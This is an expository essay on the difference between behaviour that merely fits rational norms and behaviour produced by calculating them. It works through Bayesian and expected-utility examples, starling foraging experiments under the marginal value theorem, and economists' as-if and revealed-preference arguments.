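# Rational description and rational calculation: can a system act rationally without computing rational rules?

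## The distinction and where it comes from

Rational description and rational calculation are two claims about a person, an animal or a machine whose behaviour agrees with a rational norm, which is a formal standard of good reasoning or choice. The main norms are logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. Rational description is the claim that the behaviour approximately matches the norm's answer, however the behaviour comes about. Rational calculation is the stronger claim that the system itself works out the answer. Psychologists, biologists and economists explain behaviour by showing that it comes close to some optimum, and critics have often replied that no real creature could do the necessary calculations. Whether this objection succeeds depends on which of the two claims the researchers are making.

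The terms come from *Fast, frugal, and rational*, a paper by the psychologists Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003). It defines rational calculation as the view that the mind works by "carrying out probabilistic, logical, or decision-theoretic operations", and rational description as the view that behaviour approximately conforms to the results that some rational calculation would yield. The paper illustrates rational description with a bird's wing. An engineer who calculated the best aerodynamic design might arrive at something close to the bird's actual wing, and the calculation would help to explain the wing's structure, even though nobody supposes that the bird did the calculation. Chater and Oaksford (2000) had already used a version of this comparison in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, where they credit it to the vision scientist David Marr.

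The two claims are compatible. An accountant who computes the return on each of two investments and buys the better one satisfies both, while the wing satisfies only the first. Chater and colleagues say that rational description does not rule out calculation. A close fit between behaviour and norm is therefore no evidence against calculation, and on its own it is weak evidence for it. Similarly, a theory can include quantities that the mind does not calculate. Many models of memory predict what people will recall from a measure of "distance" between the item in front of them and items in store. Modellers do not usually think that the mind measures this distance, just as gravity depends on the distance between planets without the planets calculating it. Chater and colleagues note that many models are vague about which of their quantities the mind is supposed to compute.

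### Bayes' rule and expected utility

Suppose that a rabbit is feeding at the edge of a field. On one morning in ten a fox is nearby. When there is a fox, the grass rustles eight times in ten; when there is none, the wind makes it rustle two times in ten. The rabbit hears a rustle. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once the evidence E has come in, which statisticians call the posterior:

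P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

For the fox this is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Equivalently, out of a hundred mornings, eight have a rustle and a fox and eighteen have a rustle but no fox, so there is a fox on eight of the twenty-six mornings with a rustle. Hearing a rustle roughly triples the probability of a fox, though wind still causes most rustles.

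Expected utility theory describes how to choose what to do. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the rational choice is the option with the highest total. Suppose a quiet morning's feeding is worth 10 to the rabbit, staying put with a fox nearby is worth −50, and bolting for the burrow is worth 0 whether or not there is a fox. Before any rustle, staying has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 10 = 4, which is better than bolting. After the rustle, staying comes to about −15.4 + 6.9 = −8.5, so the rabbit should run.

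A rabbit that runs whenever it hears a rustle does this without representing probabilities or utilities, so rational description is true of it but rational calculation is not. If the season turns windy and the grass rustles on six in ten fox-free mornings, the probability of a fox after a rustle falls to 0.08 / 0.62, or about 0.13. Staying is then worth about 2.3, and the best choice is to keep eating. The rabbit with the reflex still runs, while one that combined its own estimates of risk and reward would stay, provided it had noticed the wind.

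Some arguments support treating these formulas as standards, not merely as calculations someone might do. For probability theory, Chater and Oaksford give the Dutch book argument. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and for another that pays a dollar if it does not. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and return one dollar whatever the weather. Any violation of the laws of probability exposes a person to some set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. Refusing to gamble does not help much, because the person still believes that the bets are fair, and that belief is bound to be false.

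The economist Maurice Allais raised a more damaging challenge to expected utility in 1953, when he pointed out that people tend to have two preferences that conflict under the theory. In the version that Chater and Oaksford use, most people would rather have a 1% chance of $5 million plus an 8% chance of $1 million than a 10% chance of $1 million. Most people would also rather have $1 million for certain than a 98% chance of $1 million, a 1% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires $5 million to have more than twice the utility of $1 million, and the second requires it to have less than twice, so no assignment of utilities allows both. Allais sided with people against the theory and concluded that it had lost its standing as a norm, so the choice of norm can itself be disputed.

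### Who derives the optimum

In 1982, Marr separated two kinds of question about a system that processes information. Computational-level questions concern what problem the system solves and why, while algorithmic-level questions concern how it solves it. (Marr's third level, the physical machinery, matters less here.) Chater and colleagues place rational norms at the computational level, where they help explain why an inference succeeds. The rabbit's reflex belongs to the algorithmic level.

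John Anderson, a cognitive psychologist, turned this way of explaining behaviour into a method in 1990 and called it rational analysis. It has six steps:

1. State precisely what the goals of the system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment in which the system has to pursue them.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computing power, and sometimes nothing at all.
4. From these three, derive the optimal behaviour function, that is, the mapping from situations to best responses.
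5. Compare the predictions of this function with what the system is observed to do.
6. Go round again, refining the assumptions.

For the rabbit, step 1 supplies the utilities and step 2 the frequencies of foxes and rustles. Step 3 can stay empty. In step 4, the biologist does the arithmetic above with pencil and paper and derives a very short function, which is to stay when it is silent and run when there is a rustle. Step 5 tests only this function, by observing when rabbits stay and when they run, so a rabbit that multiplied probabilities would do no better on the test than one with a reflex. Chater and Oaksford therefore describe the optimal behaviour function as "an explanatory tool, not part of an agent's cognitive equipment".

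They answer the objection that rational calculation is too hard in the same way. Exact calculation in logic, probability theory and decision theory is typically intractable for complex problems, meaning that no computer program could finish it with the time and memory that a brain has. This is a serious objection to any theory that says the animal does the calculation, but only an inconvenience for the scientist at step 4. Aerodynamic equations are also hard to solve, but birds can fly without solving them.

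Chater and colleagues concede a limit to this answer. Evolution or long learning can build in a good response to familiar circumstances, but behaviour that varies flexibly with the circumstances requires some calculation on the spot. Their example is perceptual organisation, the way the visual system groups what is in view into objects and surfaces. One of the two leading theories holds that the system looks for the simplest grouping, and the other that it looks for the most probable one. Both searches are intractable, so the system can at best approximate them, and researchers disagree about which features of perception come from the optimum and which from the approximation. The concession matters because people usually have flexible behaviour in mind when they call something intelligent.

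Step 6 raises a different suspicion, that an analyst who kept adjusting the goals and the environment could perhaps make any behaviour look rational. Chater and Oaksford reply that a rational explanation must meet the ordinary scientific standards of being simple, independently plausible and consistent with what else is known. Analysts also normally revise steps 1 to 3 and leave the laws of probability unchanged. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the goals and the model of the environment need support from outside the behaviour under study. An analyst who set the value of a fox at −50 only because that number made the predictions match the rabbit's behaviour would have explained very little.

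### The dispute behind the 2003 paper

Chater and his co-authors were answering a challenge from Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), whose *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* attacked what they called the classical view, that the laws of human inference are the laws of probability and statistics. They traced this view from Pierre Laplace through George Boole to Jean Piaget and found it still present in psychology, behavioural ecology and economics. They argued that in real situations, with many overlapping pieces of information, it would make the mind a "supercalculator" that carries around the collected works of the great statisticians. They instead followed Herbert Simon, who held that organisms with little time and knowledge settle for an option that is good enough. In their account, minds use heuristics, simple procedures that ignore some of the available information, and we should judge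 these procedures against the environment in which minds evolved. Gigerenzer and Goldstein offered one heuristic, Take-the-Best, as an existence proof that a procedure can succeed in the real world without satisfying the classical norms.

Chater and colleagues answer that this attack applies to rational calculation, which few of its supposed targets believe in. Behavioural ecologists expressly deny that animals calculate their best strategies. Most economists say only that people act as if they calculated, a position Milton Friedman defended in 1953. The attack does apply to mental logic, the theory that people reason by carrying out steps of proof, but that is one school within psychology. Gigerenzer, writing with Peter Todd in 1999, acknowledged that defenders of unbounded rationality generally mean it in the as-if sense. Chater and colleagues remark that he would then have to show what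 is wrong with that sense, and that he and Todd do not pursue the matter.

Chater and colleagues also make a positive argument, that explaining why a simple heuristic works requires a norm. They point to cases in which the procedure came first and the explanation later. The Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972, a formula for how animals learn that one event signals another, had no clear rational basis when its inventors proposed it. Later work showed that in the long run it approximates the optimal solution in a probabilistic theory of causal reasoning. They also argue that natural selection cannot replace such an explanation, because it explains why animals have procedures that work but not what about the procedures and the environment makes them work.

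In a 1997 passage that Chater and Oaksford quote, Jonathan Evans and David Over distinguish two kinds of rationality. Someone has rationality1 when they think or act in a way that is generally reliable and efficient for achieving their goals. Someone has rationality2 when they think or act for a reason that a normative theory sanctions. Evans and Over hold that people have a great deal of rationality1 but only a limited capacity for rationality2. Chater and Oaksford object that if formal norms had nothing to do with everyday thinking, its consistent success would be unexplained. If everyday thinking approximates the norms, they argue, we should expect it to succeed, because the norms can be proved to be principles of good inference and choice.

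The objection is a good one against one reading of Evans and Over. If they mean that norms play no part in explaining why people succeed, even the rabbit is a difficulty for them. Anyone who explains why a rabbit does well to run when it hears a rustle will mention how often a rustle means a fox and how much worse a fox is than missing a meal, and this explanation uses Bayes' rule and expected utility without naming them.

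But rationality2 concerns the agent's own reasons. The biologist has a reason, backed by a norm, for thinking that the rabbit does well to run, but that does not give the rabbit a reason to run. Evans and Over could accept everything about step 4 and still maintain that people mostly reach their goals without reasoning from norms. Chater and colleagues nearly agree, calling it "inconceivably unlikely" that the mind carries out the postulated calculations in most cases. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what explains people's success rather than what goes on in their heads.

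Chater and Oaksford themselves raise a worry that makes rationality2 harder to do without. If rationality were only a matter of good results, they write, a successful way of thinking would be no different from a stomach that digests well, yet rationality does not apply to stomachs. They direct this at people who would define rationality by outcomes, but it also bears on rational description, because wings satisfy rational description and rationality does not apply to them either. Something other than fitting a rational description must distinguish a reasoner, and having reasons of one's own is an obvious candidate. Chater and colleagues warn that to give up norms is to treat thought as a "collection of uninterpreted procedures". Even if they are right, the wing shows that approximating a norm does not turn a procedure into reasoning.

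Mathematics can explain behavior without being a standard that the behavior ought to meet, as aerodynamics explains the flight of birds. Probability theory might explain the success of a heuristic in the same way, as the mathematics of frequencies and payoffs, and the explanation wouldn't need the further claim that the animal ought to obey it. The argument from success makes a strong case that such explanations need the mathematics, but the claim that reasoners ought to obey it rests on other arguments, such as the Dutch book argument.

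### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Chater and colleagues note in a footnote that their distinction is directly related to an older one between rule-described behaviour, which fits a rule, and rule-following behaviour, which comes from a process that uses the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated physical equations correctly describe her movements, but she doesn't need to know any of them to keep her balance.

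Much of this argument took place in linguistics. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars. The grammars admit exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the half who learned it. For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it truly describes it, but guides behavior only if it helps cause it, which requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it. Native English speakers' speech fits both grammars without being guided by either, so they obey the rules only in the way that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies.

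Noam Chomsky and his followers held a position in between. On their view, native speakers have a particular grammar in mind, although they cannot state it, and the linguist has to identify it among all the grammars that would admit the same sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) reports that linguists of this school typically regard transformations, the operations that turn one sentence structure into another, as mentally real. Another entry in the encyclopedia describes this tacit knowledge as a cognitive state and more than a disposition to behave. Slezak (2007), in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, defends the position and finds it already in Descartes, who thought that judging distance with two eyes "implicitly contains a reasoning quite similar to that used by surveyors". Slezak also reports an objection from Cecilia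 Wolf-Devine, a modern critic of Descartes, who wanted to separate the claim that we know distance by a natural geometry from the claim that we actually use geometry. Her distinction is close to the one between description and calculation.

Quine granted that Chomsky's doctrine would be interesting if true, and asked for the evidence. Suppose that one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. If both admit the same sentences, a linguist cannot tell which one a speaker uses from the sentences the speaker accepts. Asking the speaker does not help, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means. The linguist needs evidence of some other observable disposition, perhaps a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences and not others. Some forty years later, King described a consensus that Chomsky had met this criticism, but argued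 in *Quine and Chomsky* that he had not.

Rational calculation requires roughly as much as Chomsky's tacit rules do. A process must use the norm, but nobody has to be able to state it, so the requirement is weaker than Quine's guiding or rationality2. Quine's problem about evidence also applies. Until the wind picks up, a rabbit with a reflex and a rabbit that calculates are like the Danish schoolboys, and a researcher can't tell them apart from a record of when they ran. The researcher would need to change the circumstances, study the timing and errors of their responses, or look inside the rabbits.

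### The return of calculation

In 2003 Chater and colleagues wrote that relatively few theorists explicitly avow rational calculation. But in his later entry on rationality for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Chater writes that many theorists "go further" than showing that thought and behaviour meet rational standards, and argue that the mind's computations themselves follow rational principles, at least approximately. They include many Bayesian cognitive scientists, who attribute probabilistic inference to perception, categorisation, causal reasoning and learning. Since exact inference is usually infeasible, some of them propose that the mind draws samples from a probability distribution instead of computing with the whole distribution. A mind that drew only a few samples would make systematic errors, and Chater suggests that this may explain some of people's errors with probabilities.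 If so, psychologists can use people's errors, as well as their successes, to test whether the mind calculates rationally.

None of this refutes the 2003 argument that rational explanation *needs* only description. But readers of a Bayesian model in psychology have to check whether it is meant only to describe behavior or also to claim that the mind performs the calculations. Calculation is also different from deliberation. Chater notes that rational models tend to do best in vision and the control of movement, which are fast and involve no reflection. If these processes involve calculation, the person is not aware of doing it.

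The entry also discusses large language models, neural networks that acquire their abilities by training on vast amounts of text. Chater observes that they reason impressively in words but do not appear to be grounded in any formal theory of reasoning. He leaves open whether such systems make formal theories of rationality unnecessary in cognitive science, or whether researchers will need those theories to explain what the networks do, as he thinks they need them for the brain. The 2003 distinction helps to answer this question. Even if no engineer programmed Bayes' rule into a network, training might have produced a process that carries out the calculation, or one that only matches its results. Either process would still need an explanation of why it works.

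To decide between description and calculation in a given case, whether the subject is a bird, a trader or a network, one has to answer four questions:

1. *Which norm does the behaviour fit?* "Optimal" has no meaning until someone has specified the goals and the environment, and people may disagree, as Allais did, about the norm itself.
2. *How closely does it fit?* Rational description claims only an approximate match, so it matters how large the departures are, and whether a simpler rule would match the behaviour just as well.
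3. *What do researchers know about the process inside?* Two procedures with the same outputs are indistinguishable from the outside, and evidence about the mechanism can separate them.
4. *What happens when conditions change?* A fixed response carries on as before, like the rabbit's in the windy season, while a system that calculates can adjust as soon as it has the new facts. The test is imperfect, because a reflex can change slowly through trial and error and a calculator can fail to notice that anything has happened. How quickly the system adjusts, and to how unfamiliar a situation, is therefore more informative than whether it adjusts at all.

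## A bird deciding when to leave a food patch

In optimal foraging theory, behavioural ecologists work out the best way for an animal to gather food and compare it with what real animals do. One standard problem is when to leave a patch of food. A starling on a good piece of lawn finds the easy grubs first, and each further grub tends to take longer to find. It could fly to fresh lawn, but it eats nothing on the way. If it leaves patches too early, it spends too much time flying, and if it leaves too late, it spends too much time searching ground it has nearly emptied.

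### The marginal value theorem

The ecologist Eric Charnov published a solution in 1976, the marginal value theorem. Dunning (1988), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, describes it as the most widely studied model of its kind. Under this theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of intake there has dropped to the "average capture rate for the habitat". This average includes travel time and is the best long-run average the habitat allows.

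Suppose that all patches are alike, that the trip between them takes T seconds, and that a bird which stays for t seconds gets g(t) items of food. One round of travelling and feeding takes T + t seconds, so the bird's long-run rate of intake is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

If the bird stays a moment longer, it gains food at the patch's current rate, g′(t). While this is higher than R(t), staying pulls the average up, just as a mark above a student's average raises the average. Once it is lower, staying pulls the average down. With diminishing returns, the average therefore peaks where the two are equal, which is also the result of setting the derivative of R(t) to zero:

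g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

For example, suppose g(t) = G·t/(t + h), where G is the number of items in the patch and h is the time it takes to find half of them. The current rate is then G·h/(t + h)². Setting this equal to the average rate gives h(t + T) = t(t + h), so the best stay is t = √(h·T).

With G = 30 and h = 5, if the trip takes 20 seconds, the bird should stay for 10 seconds, collect 20 of the 30 items and average 0.67 items a second. If the trip takes 80 seconds, it should stay for 20 seconds, collect 24 items and average 0.24 items a second. The best length of stay doesn't depend on G. If every patch became twice as rich, the bird would eat twice as much but should still leave at the same moment.

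The peak is fairly flat. With 20-second trips, a bird that stayed for 5 or 20 seconds would still average 0.6 items a second, 10% below the maximum. A rough rule can therefore do nearly as well as a perfect one, and researchers learn more from how long birds stay than from how much they eat.

Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists the model's strong assumptions. One is that the forager is completely informed. It "knows" the model's parameters (the quotation marks are his), recognises each type of patch on arrival, and doesn't use anything it might learn while foraging. This would be hard to believe as a theory of a starling's mind, but in a rational description it only sets the standard, and a real bird that has to learn about its habitat can fall short of it.

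The goal of maximising the rate of food intake is also an assumption. Natural selection favours reproductive success, and biologists use this rate as a measurable substitute for it. Chater and Oaksford accept such local goals as long as they serve a larger one. Eating more usually helps an animal survive and breed, whereas burning as much energy as possible while searching would not.

Chater and colleagues use foraging to show how an analyst might properly revise the goals and the model of the environment. An animal may need to avoid variable returns as well as low ones, because a single bad day could kill it. How much food it needs by dusk depends on how long and cold the night will be. It may also only be able to judge amounts of food roughly. A biologist can check each suggestion without looking at when the animal leaves a patch.

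### Rules a bird could use

Biologists have proposed several simple rules that birds might actually follow. A bird might leave after a fixed number of items, after a fixed time, or when the wait for the next item passes some limit, known as a giving-up time. In a habitat where every patch and every trip is the same, each of these rules can produce the leaving time that the theorem predicts. With 20-second trips in the worked example, the bird would leave after 20 items, after 10 seconds, or when the gap between items reached 1.5 seconds.

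Suppose the bird lands on a patch with 60 items, in a habitat where nearly all the others have 30. It should stay until the patch's rate falls to 0.67 items a second, which takes about 16 seconds. A bird using the giving-up rule does this. A bird with the fixed-time rule leaves after 10 seconds, and a bird that counts to 20 leaves after 2.5, even though this is the best patch it has found. On a patch with only 15 items, the counting bird would never leave. But the right limit for the giving-up rule depends on the length of the trips. When they take 80 seconds, the bird should tolerate gaps of about 4 seconds, and if it keeps its old limit of 1.5, it gets about 7% less food than it could.

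A more flexible bird could keep a running average of its intake rate, including travel time, and leave whenever the patch yields less than that. Suppose its trips take 20 seconds and it has been staying too long, 20 seconds per patch, for an average of 0.6. It now leaves when the patch's yield falls to 0.6, after 10.8 seconds, and its average rises to almost 0.67. After the next adjustment, it leaves at almost exactly 10 seconds. The bird reaches the optimum without calculating it, because each rise in its average makes it leave the next patch sooner. This is closer to rational calculation than counting to 20, because the bird compares the two rates that the theorem says should be equal when it leaves, but it still doesn't derive that rule.

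Such a bird needs a memory, but if it averages over weeks it will be slow to notice a change in the habitat, and if it averages over minutes it will react to chance events. Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues point out in *Starlings exploiting patches* (1990) that the theorem doesn't specify how long the memory should be. Richard Cowie, who tested the theorem on great tits in 1977, suggested that foragers use a "memory window" of recent experience, but nobody formulated the idea precisely. Cuthill and his co-authors set out to measure how far back a starling's memory goes.

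### Starlings with unpredictable journeys

Two earlier experiments had supported the theorem. In 1984 Alejandro Kacelnik reported training wild starlings to collect mealworms for their young from a dispenser that made them wait longer for each successive worm. He varied the travel time by changing the distance between the dispenser and the nest. Innes Cuthill ran a laboratory version in 1985, in which captive birds had to fly back and forth between two perches before they could feed. In both experiments the birds took more items per visit when the trips were longer, and Cuthill and colleagues report that the theorem accurately predicted the average number. But travel time never varied within a session, so a bird that remembered only its last trip would have done just as well as one that remembered them all.

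In the 1990 experiment, a computer randomly set the trip before each visit to the feeder at either 5 or 60 flights between the perches, with equal odds. At the feeder, the bird earned food by hopping on another perch. The first item came after one hop and the next ones after totals of 3, 7, 14, 28 and 54, so each item took more hops than the last. Six wild-caught starlings lived under these conditions for about two weeks, earning nearly all of their food this way. The researchers analysed the last six days.

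In this environment, a bird gets the highest long-run rate by ignoring the trip it has just made, because the next trip is equally likely to be long or short whatever the last one was. In the worked example, if trips of 20 and 80 seconds came up at random, the best stay would be about 16 seconds after either.

All six starlings took more food after a long trip than after a short one. They typically took between one and four items after a short trip, and between 0.67 and 0.94 of an item more after a long one. That difference varied with the trips before the last one, but those earlier trips had no detectable effect. The difference was smaller than the theorem predicts for a bird that behaves as if every future trip will be like the last, so the starlings were not behaving that way.

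A full crop might have explained this, because a bird that always fills up to the same level has more room after a long trip. To test this, the researchers gave six other starlings the same unpredictable trips, but with a feeder that delivered an item for every five hops and stopped after the fifth item. The best policy here is to take all five items however long the trip, and the birds usually did. The length of the last trip did not affect how often they took all five, which counts against the crop explanation.

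Cuthill and colleagues think it more likely that starlings estimate travel time with a memory that gives the latest trip a heavy weight. In symbols:

new estimate = w × last trip + (1 − w) × old estimate

where w is a fraction close to one. They cannot rule out that earlier trips count for a little, because with random trips the old estimate would hover around the same value and its influence would be hard to see.

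This rule is wrong for the experiment, but it may be right for a starling in the wild. If long trips tend to follow long trips, and the habitat changes with time rather than with each visit, then the last trip is a good guide to the next one. The researchers modelled habitats that switched between long and short trips at very different speeds. A forager that gave some weight to the last trip lost some intake in some habitats but did better overall than one that relied only on the average. In the worked example, when trips are random, a bird that stays 10 seconds after a short trip and 20 after a long one loses about 2% of its possible intake. When short and long trips come in long runs, a bird that always stays 16 seconds loses about 5% during runs of short trips and 1% during runs of long trips.

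The researchers also consider whether starlings act as if their feeding could be interrupted at any moment. Their mathematics shows that this alone would not explain the birds' behaviour, because when trips are random, even a bird that expected interruptions should stay equally long after both kinds of trip. The bird would also have to expect trips to come in runs.

The theorem describes starlings well when travel times are steady and less well when they fluctuate, and the way the birds deviate from it is evidence about how they decide. They had experienced at least six days of random trips before the visits that the researchers analysed, yet they still treated the last trip as informative. A simple memory rule easily explains this, but a bird that calculated might do the same if it started with a very firm belief that trips of similar length come in runs. The researchers suggest giving starlings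 a light that signals how long the next trip will be. If birds that had learned what the light meant adjusted their stay at once, a weighted memory of past trips could not be the whole explanation.

### Does evolution already explain it?

Starlings with better leaving rules raised more young, and today's starlings inherited those rules. Chater and colleagues argue that this explanation of why starlings feed well leaves out what makes a rule good. For example, selection should favour short memories in a habitat where long and short trips come in runs, and long memories where trips are random. Selection favours what works in both habitats, so to predict which memory will win in each, a biologist has to work out how much food a bird would get with each memory. Appealing to natural selection therefore doesn't make this analysis unnecessary.

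Chater and colleagues also consider a subtler version of the objection. Analysts refine a rational model in rounds until it fits, much as evolution refines an animal until it fits its environment. Rational analysis might therefore succeed only where evolution could have produced the behaviour, and an evolutionary explanation would then always serve equally well. They reply that the two explanations would answer different questions even if they always succeeded together. The mathematical explanation does not depend on the animal's history, because a leaving rule benefits a starling for the same reasons whether the bird learned it last week or inherited it.

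This independence is useful because behaviour can fit the optimum well even if selection did not produce it. In the late 1970s Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the assumption that natural selection must be responsible for every trait. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, attacks of this kind prompted a burst of research on foraging. Even if Gould and Lewontin are right, biologists can use the marginal value theorem to explain why a starling's rule works, but they need evidence about inheritance and learning to explain how the starling came to have it.

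### Starlings and stomachs

Chater and Oaksford raise the worry that stomachs digest well without being rational. This worry is harder to answer in the case of foraging, because the marginal value theorem can also apply to a gut. A gut absorbs nutrients from a meal quickly at first and then more slowly, and it absorbs little while it empties and refills. The best time to move the meal along is therefore when the rate of absorption falls to the long-run average. The same equation gives the best time for a starling to leave a food patch.

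Chater and Oaksford reply that optimality is not the same as rationality. They require that whatever an animal optimises should serve some larger goal, and they admit that this is circular as a definition of rationality. This requirement does not exclude stomachs, since digestion serves survival as directly as foraging does. They also reply that a stomach has no beliefs, desires or knowledge and makes no decisions or inferences. They conclude that nobody can usefully treat it as an information processor, or give its behaviour a rational analysis.

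This second reply is more convincing, but it relies on what goes on inside the system, which rational description leaves open. The starling also meets its standard only in part. The bird uses information, since it registers how long its last trip was and changes its stay accordingly. But it may not believe anything about the next trip, because a weighted average of past trips would produce the same behaviour without any such belief. Even the distinction between using information and not using it is unclear, because a stomach adjusts how fast it empties according to what it contains.

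Kacelnik later separated three senses of rationality. Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or an action rational because of the reasoning that led to it. Economists ask whether an individual's choices are consistent, so that they could all come from maximising some single quantity. Biologists call behaviour rational if, in the circumstances in which the species evolved, it maximises inclusive fitness, an animal's success in passing on its genes, including through its relatives.

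The starling is most plausibly rational in the biological sense. Its rule for leaving a patch does well when travel times are steady, and the random trips in the cage don't count against it unless wild starlings face random trips too. The claim still depends on food intake being a fair substitute for fitness, and on successive trips in the wild tending to be similar in length, which Cuthill and colleagues did not establish. The evidence for rationality in the economic sense is mixed. A bird that takes more food after a long trip than after a short one, when its prospects are identical, is not consistently maximising its long-run intake, although an economist could make its behaviour consistent by supposing that it expects the next trip to resemble the last. The experiments give no reason to think that the starling is rational in the philosophical sense, because they contain no evidence that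 it reasons about when to leave.

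## Consumers and traders in economics

Economists explain what people buy and sell much as ecologists explain when a starling leaves a patch. They assume that a shopper gets as much utility as her budget allows and that a firm makes as much profit as it can. When critics object that nobody does the necessary calculations, economists usually give the reply that Milton Friedman set out in his 1953 essay.

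### Friedman's billiard player

Friedman thought we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the equations of motion, judges every angle exactly and calculates in an instant. Nobody believes that players do this. The predictions succeed because someone who could not somehow arrive at much the same shots would not be an expert. Similarly, economists predict that a firm will expand production until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. A manager may tell an interviewer that he prices at average cost, but Friedman thought that we learn no more from this than from a billiard player's remark that he just figures it out, and that economists should judge the theory by whether it predicts what firms do.

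He also gave a reason to expect firms to fit the theory. Whether its manager decides by habit, calculation or chance, a firm whose decisions happen to come close to maximizing profit will prosper and grow, while others will run out of money. This argument works best for firms that face stiff competition, and much less well for consumers, who don't go out of business when they make bad purchases.

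Friedman's example of leaves on a tree shows the limits of the as-if approach. Leaves grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible and could move at once to any free position. Friedman granted that a theory of how sunlight makes leaves grow is more attractive, but he thought this was because it belongs to a more general theory with more testable implications, not because its assumptions are more realistic. But an accurate account of a process often predicts more. If a gardener turns a potted tree around, its leaves will be thickest on the shady side for a while, which the growth theory predicts and the as-if theory doesn't.

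The billiard player first appeared in a paper that Friedman wrote with the statistician Leonard Savage. The economist John Kay complains that, fifty years later, economists were still using the argument to justify implausible assumptions.

### Reading preferences from purchases

Paul Samuelson had already gone further in removing mental states from the theory. In his revealed preference approach, which he began in 1938, the economist observes people's choices and asks whether any utility function would summarise them, without treating utility as a feeling that causes those choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits Samuelson, together with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with shifting economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose.

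Suppose a shopper has $12 a week for apples and bread. In one week apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost her only $9. Her first purchase reveals that she prefers the basket with more bread, and her second that she prefers the one with more apples, so no utility function fits both purchases.

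Samuelson's weak axiom rules out direct contradictions like this one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom in 1950 to chains of purchases, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It also describes Sydney Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies a condition of this kind, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

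Economists can also measure how inconsistent a shopper's choices are by calculating how far her budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared. In the example, it disappears when both budgets fall to $9, or 75% of what she had, so she scores 0.75. A shopper who never contradicts herself scores 1.

A shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on bread will get a perfect score, because her choices never contradict each other, whatever the prices. This split is also the best choice for anyone whose utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. At the first week's prices she buys 6 apples and 3 loaves, for a product of 18, and moving $2 in either direction lowers it to 16. She finds this best choice just by dividing her money by two. No change in prices or income will distinguish her from a shopper who calculates how to maximise that product.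 Telling them both that the bread is mouldy might, because the maximiser would revise the value of bread while the other would keep spending half her money on it.

### What Savage's theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with choices between gambles whose probabilities the chooser already knows. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three:

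- *Ordering.* She can compare any two gambles, and if she likes P at least as much as Q and Q at least as much as R, she likes P at least as much as R.
- *Continuity.* If Q lies between P and R in her ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to her as Q.
- *Independence.* If she likes P at least as much as Q, she still does after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of R.

In 1954 Savage extended the result to choices where the probabilities aren't given. He considered acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. Bringing an umbrella, for example, leads to one outcome if it rains and another if it doesn't. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.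 If each outcome has the same utility in every state, the probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem shows only that such a person's preferences can be represented by these probabilities and utilities, not that she has them in her head. Other representations fit her preferences equally well. Chater and Oaksford mention a consumer who wonders whether to buy a service agreement for her washing machine. Suppose that a repair would cost $300 and that she would pay up to $60 for the agreement. She might think the machine has a 20% chance of breaking down and value a dollar the same whether or not it breaks. Or she might think the chance is only 10% but value a dollar 2.25 times as much when the machine is broken. She would accept and refuse exactly the same bets on the machine in both cases. Savage's proviso about outcomes selects the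 20% figure, but none of her choices show that the proviso is true of her.

In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda described another alternative, which replaces each probability p with a number b = 1 + 9p, so that belief runs from 1 to 10. The consumer's 20% becomes 2.8, and her 80% for no breakdown becomes 8.2. If she subtracts 1 from each number and divides by 9 before weighing the outcomes, she makes all the same choices. The conversion resembles one from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the new numbers break a law of probability, because 2.8 and 8.2 add up to 11 while certainty is 10. Anyone who infers from her choices that her beliefs obey the laws of probability must explain why the old numbers, rather than the new ones, are her real degrees of belief.

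Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that objections of this kind prevent such theorems from serving as a foundation for decision theory. They added that the theorems don't apply to real people, who violate the axioms. One could reply, following Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, that to have a belief is to be well predicted by someone who attributes it, and that the ordinary numbers give the simplest prediction. This reply makes the probabilities real by using a weaker standard for what counts as real, and it doesn't support rational calculation.

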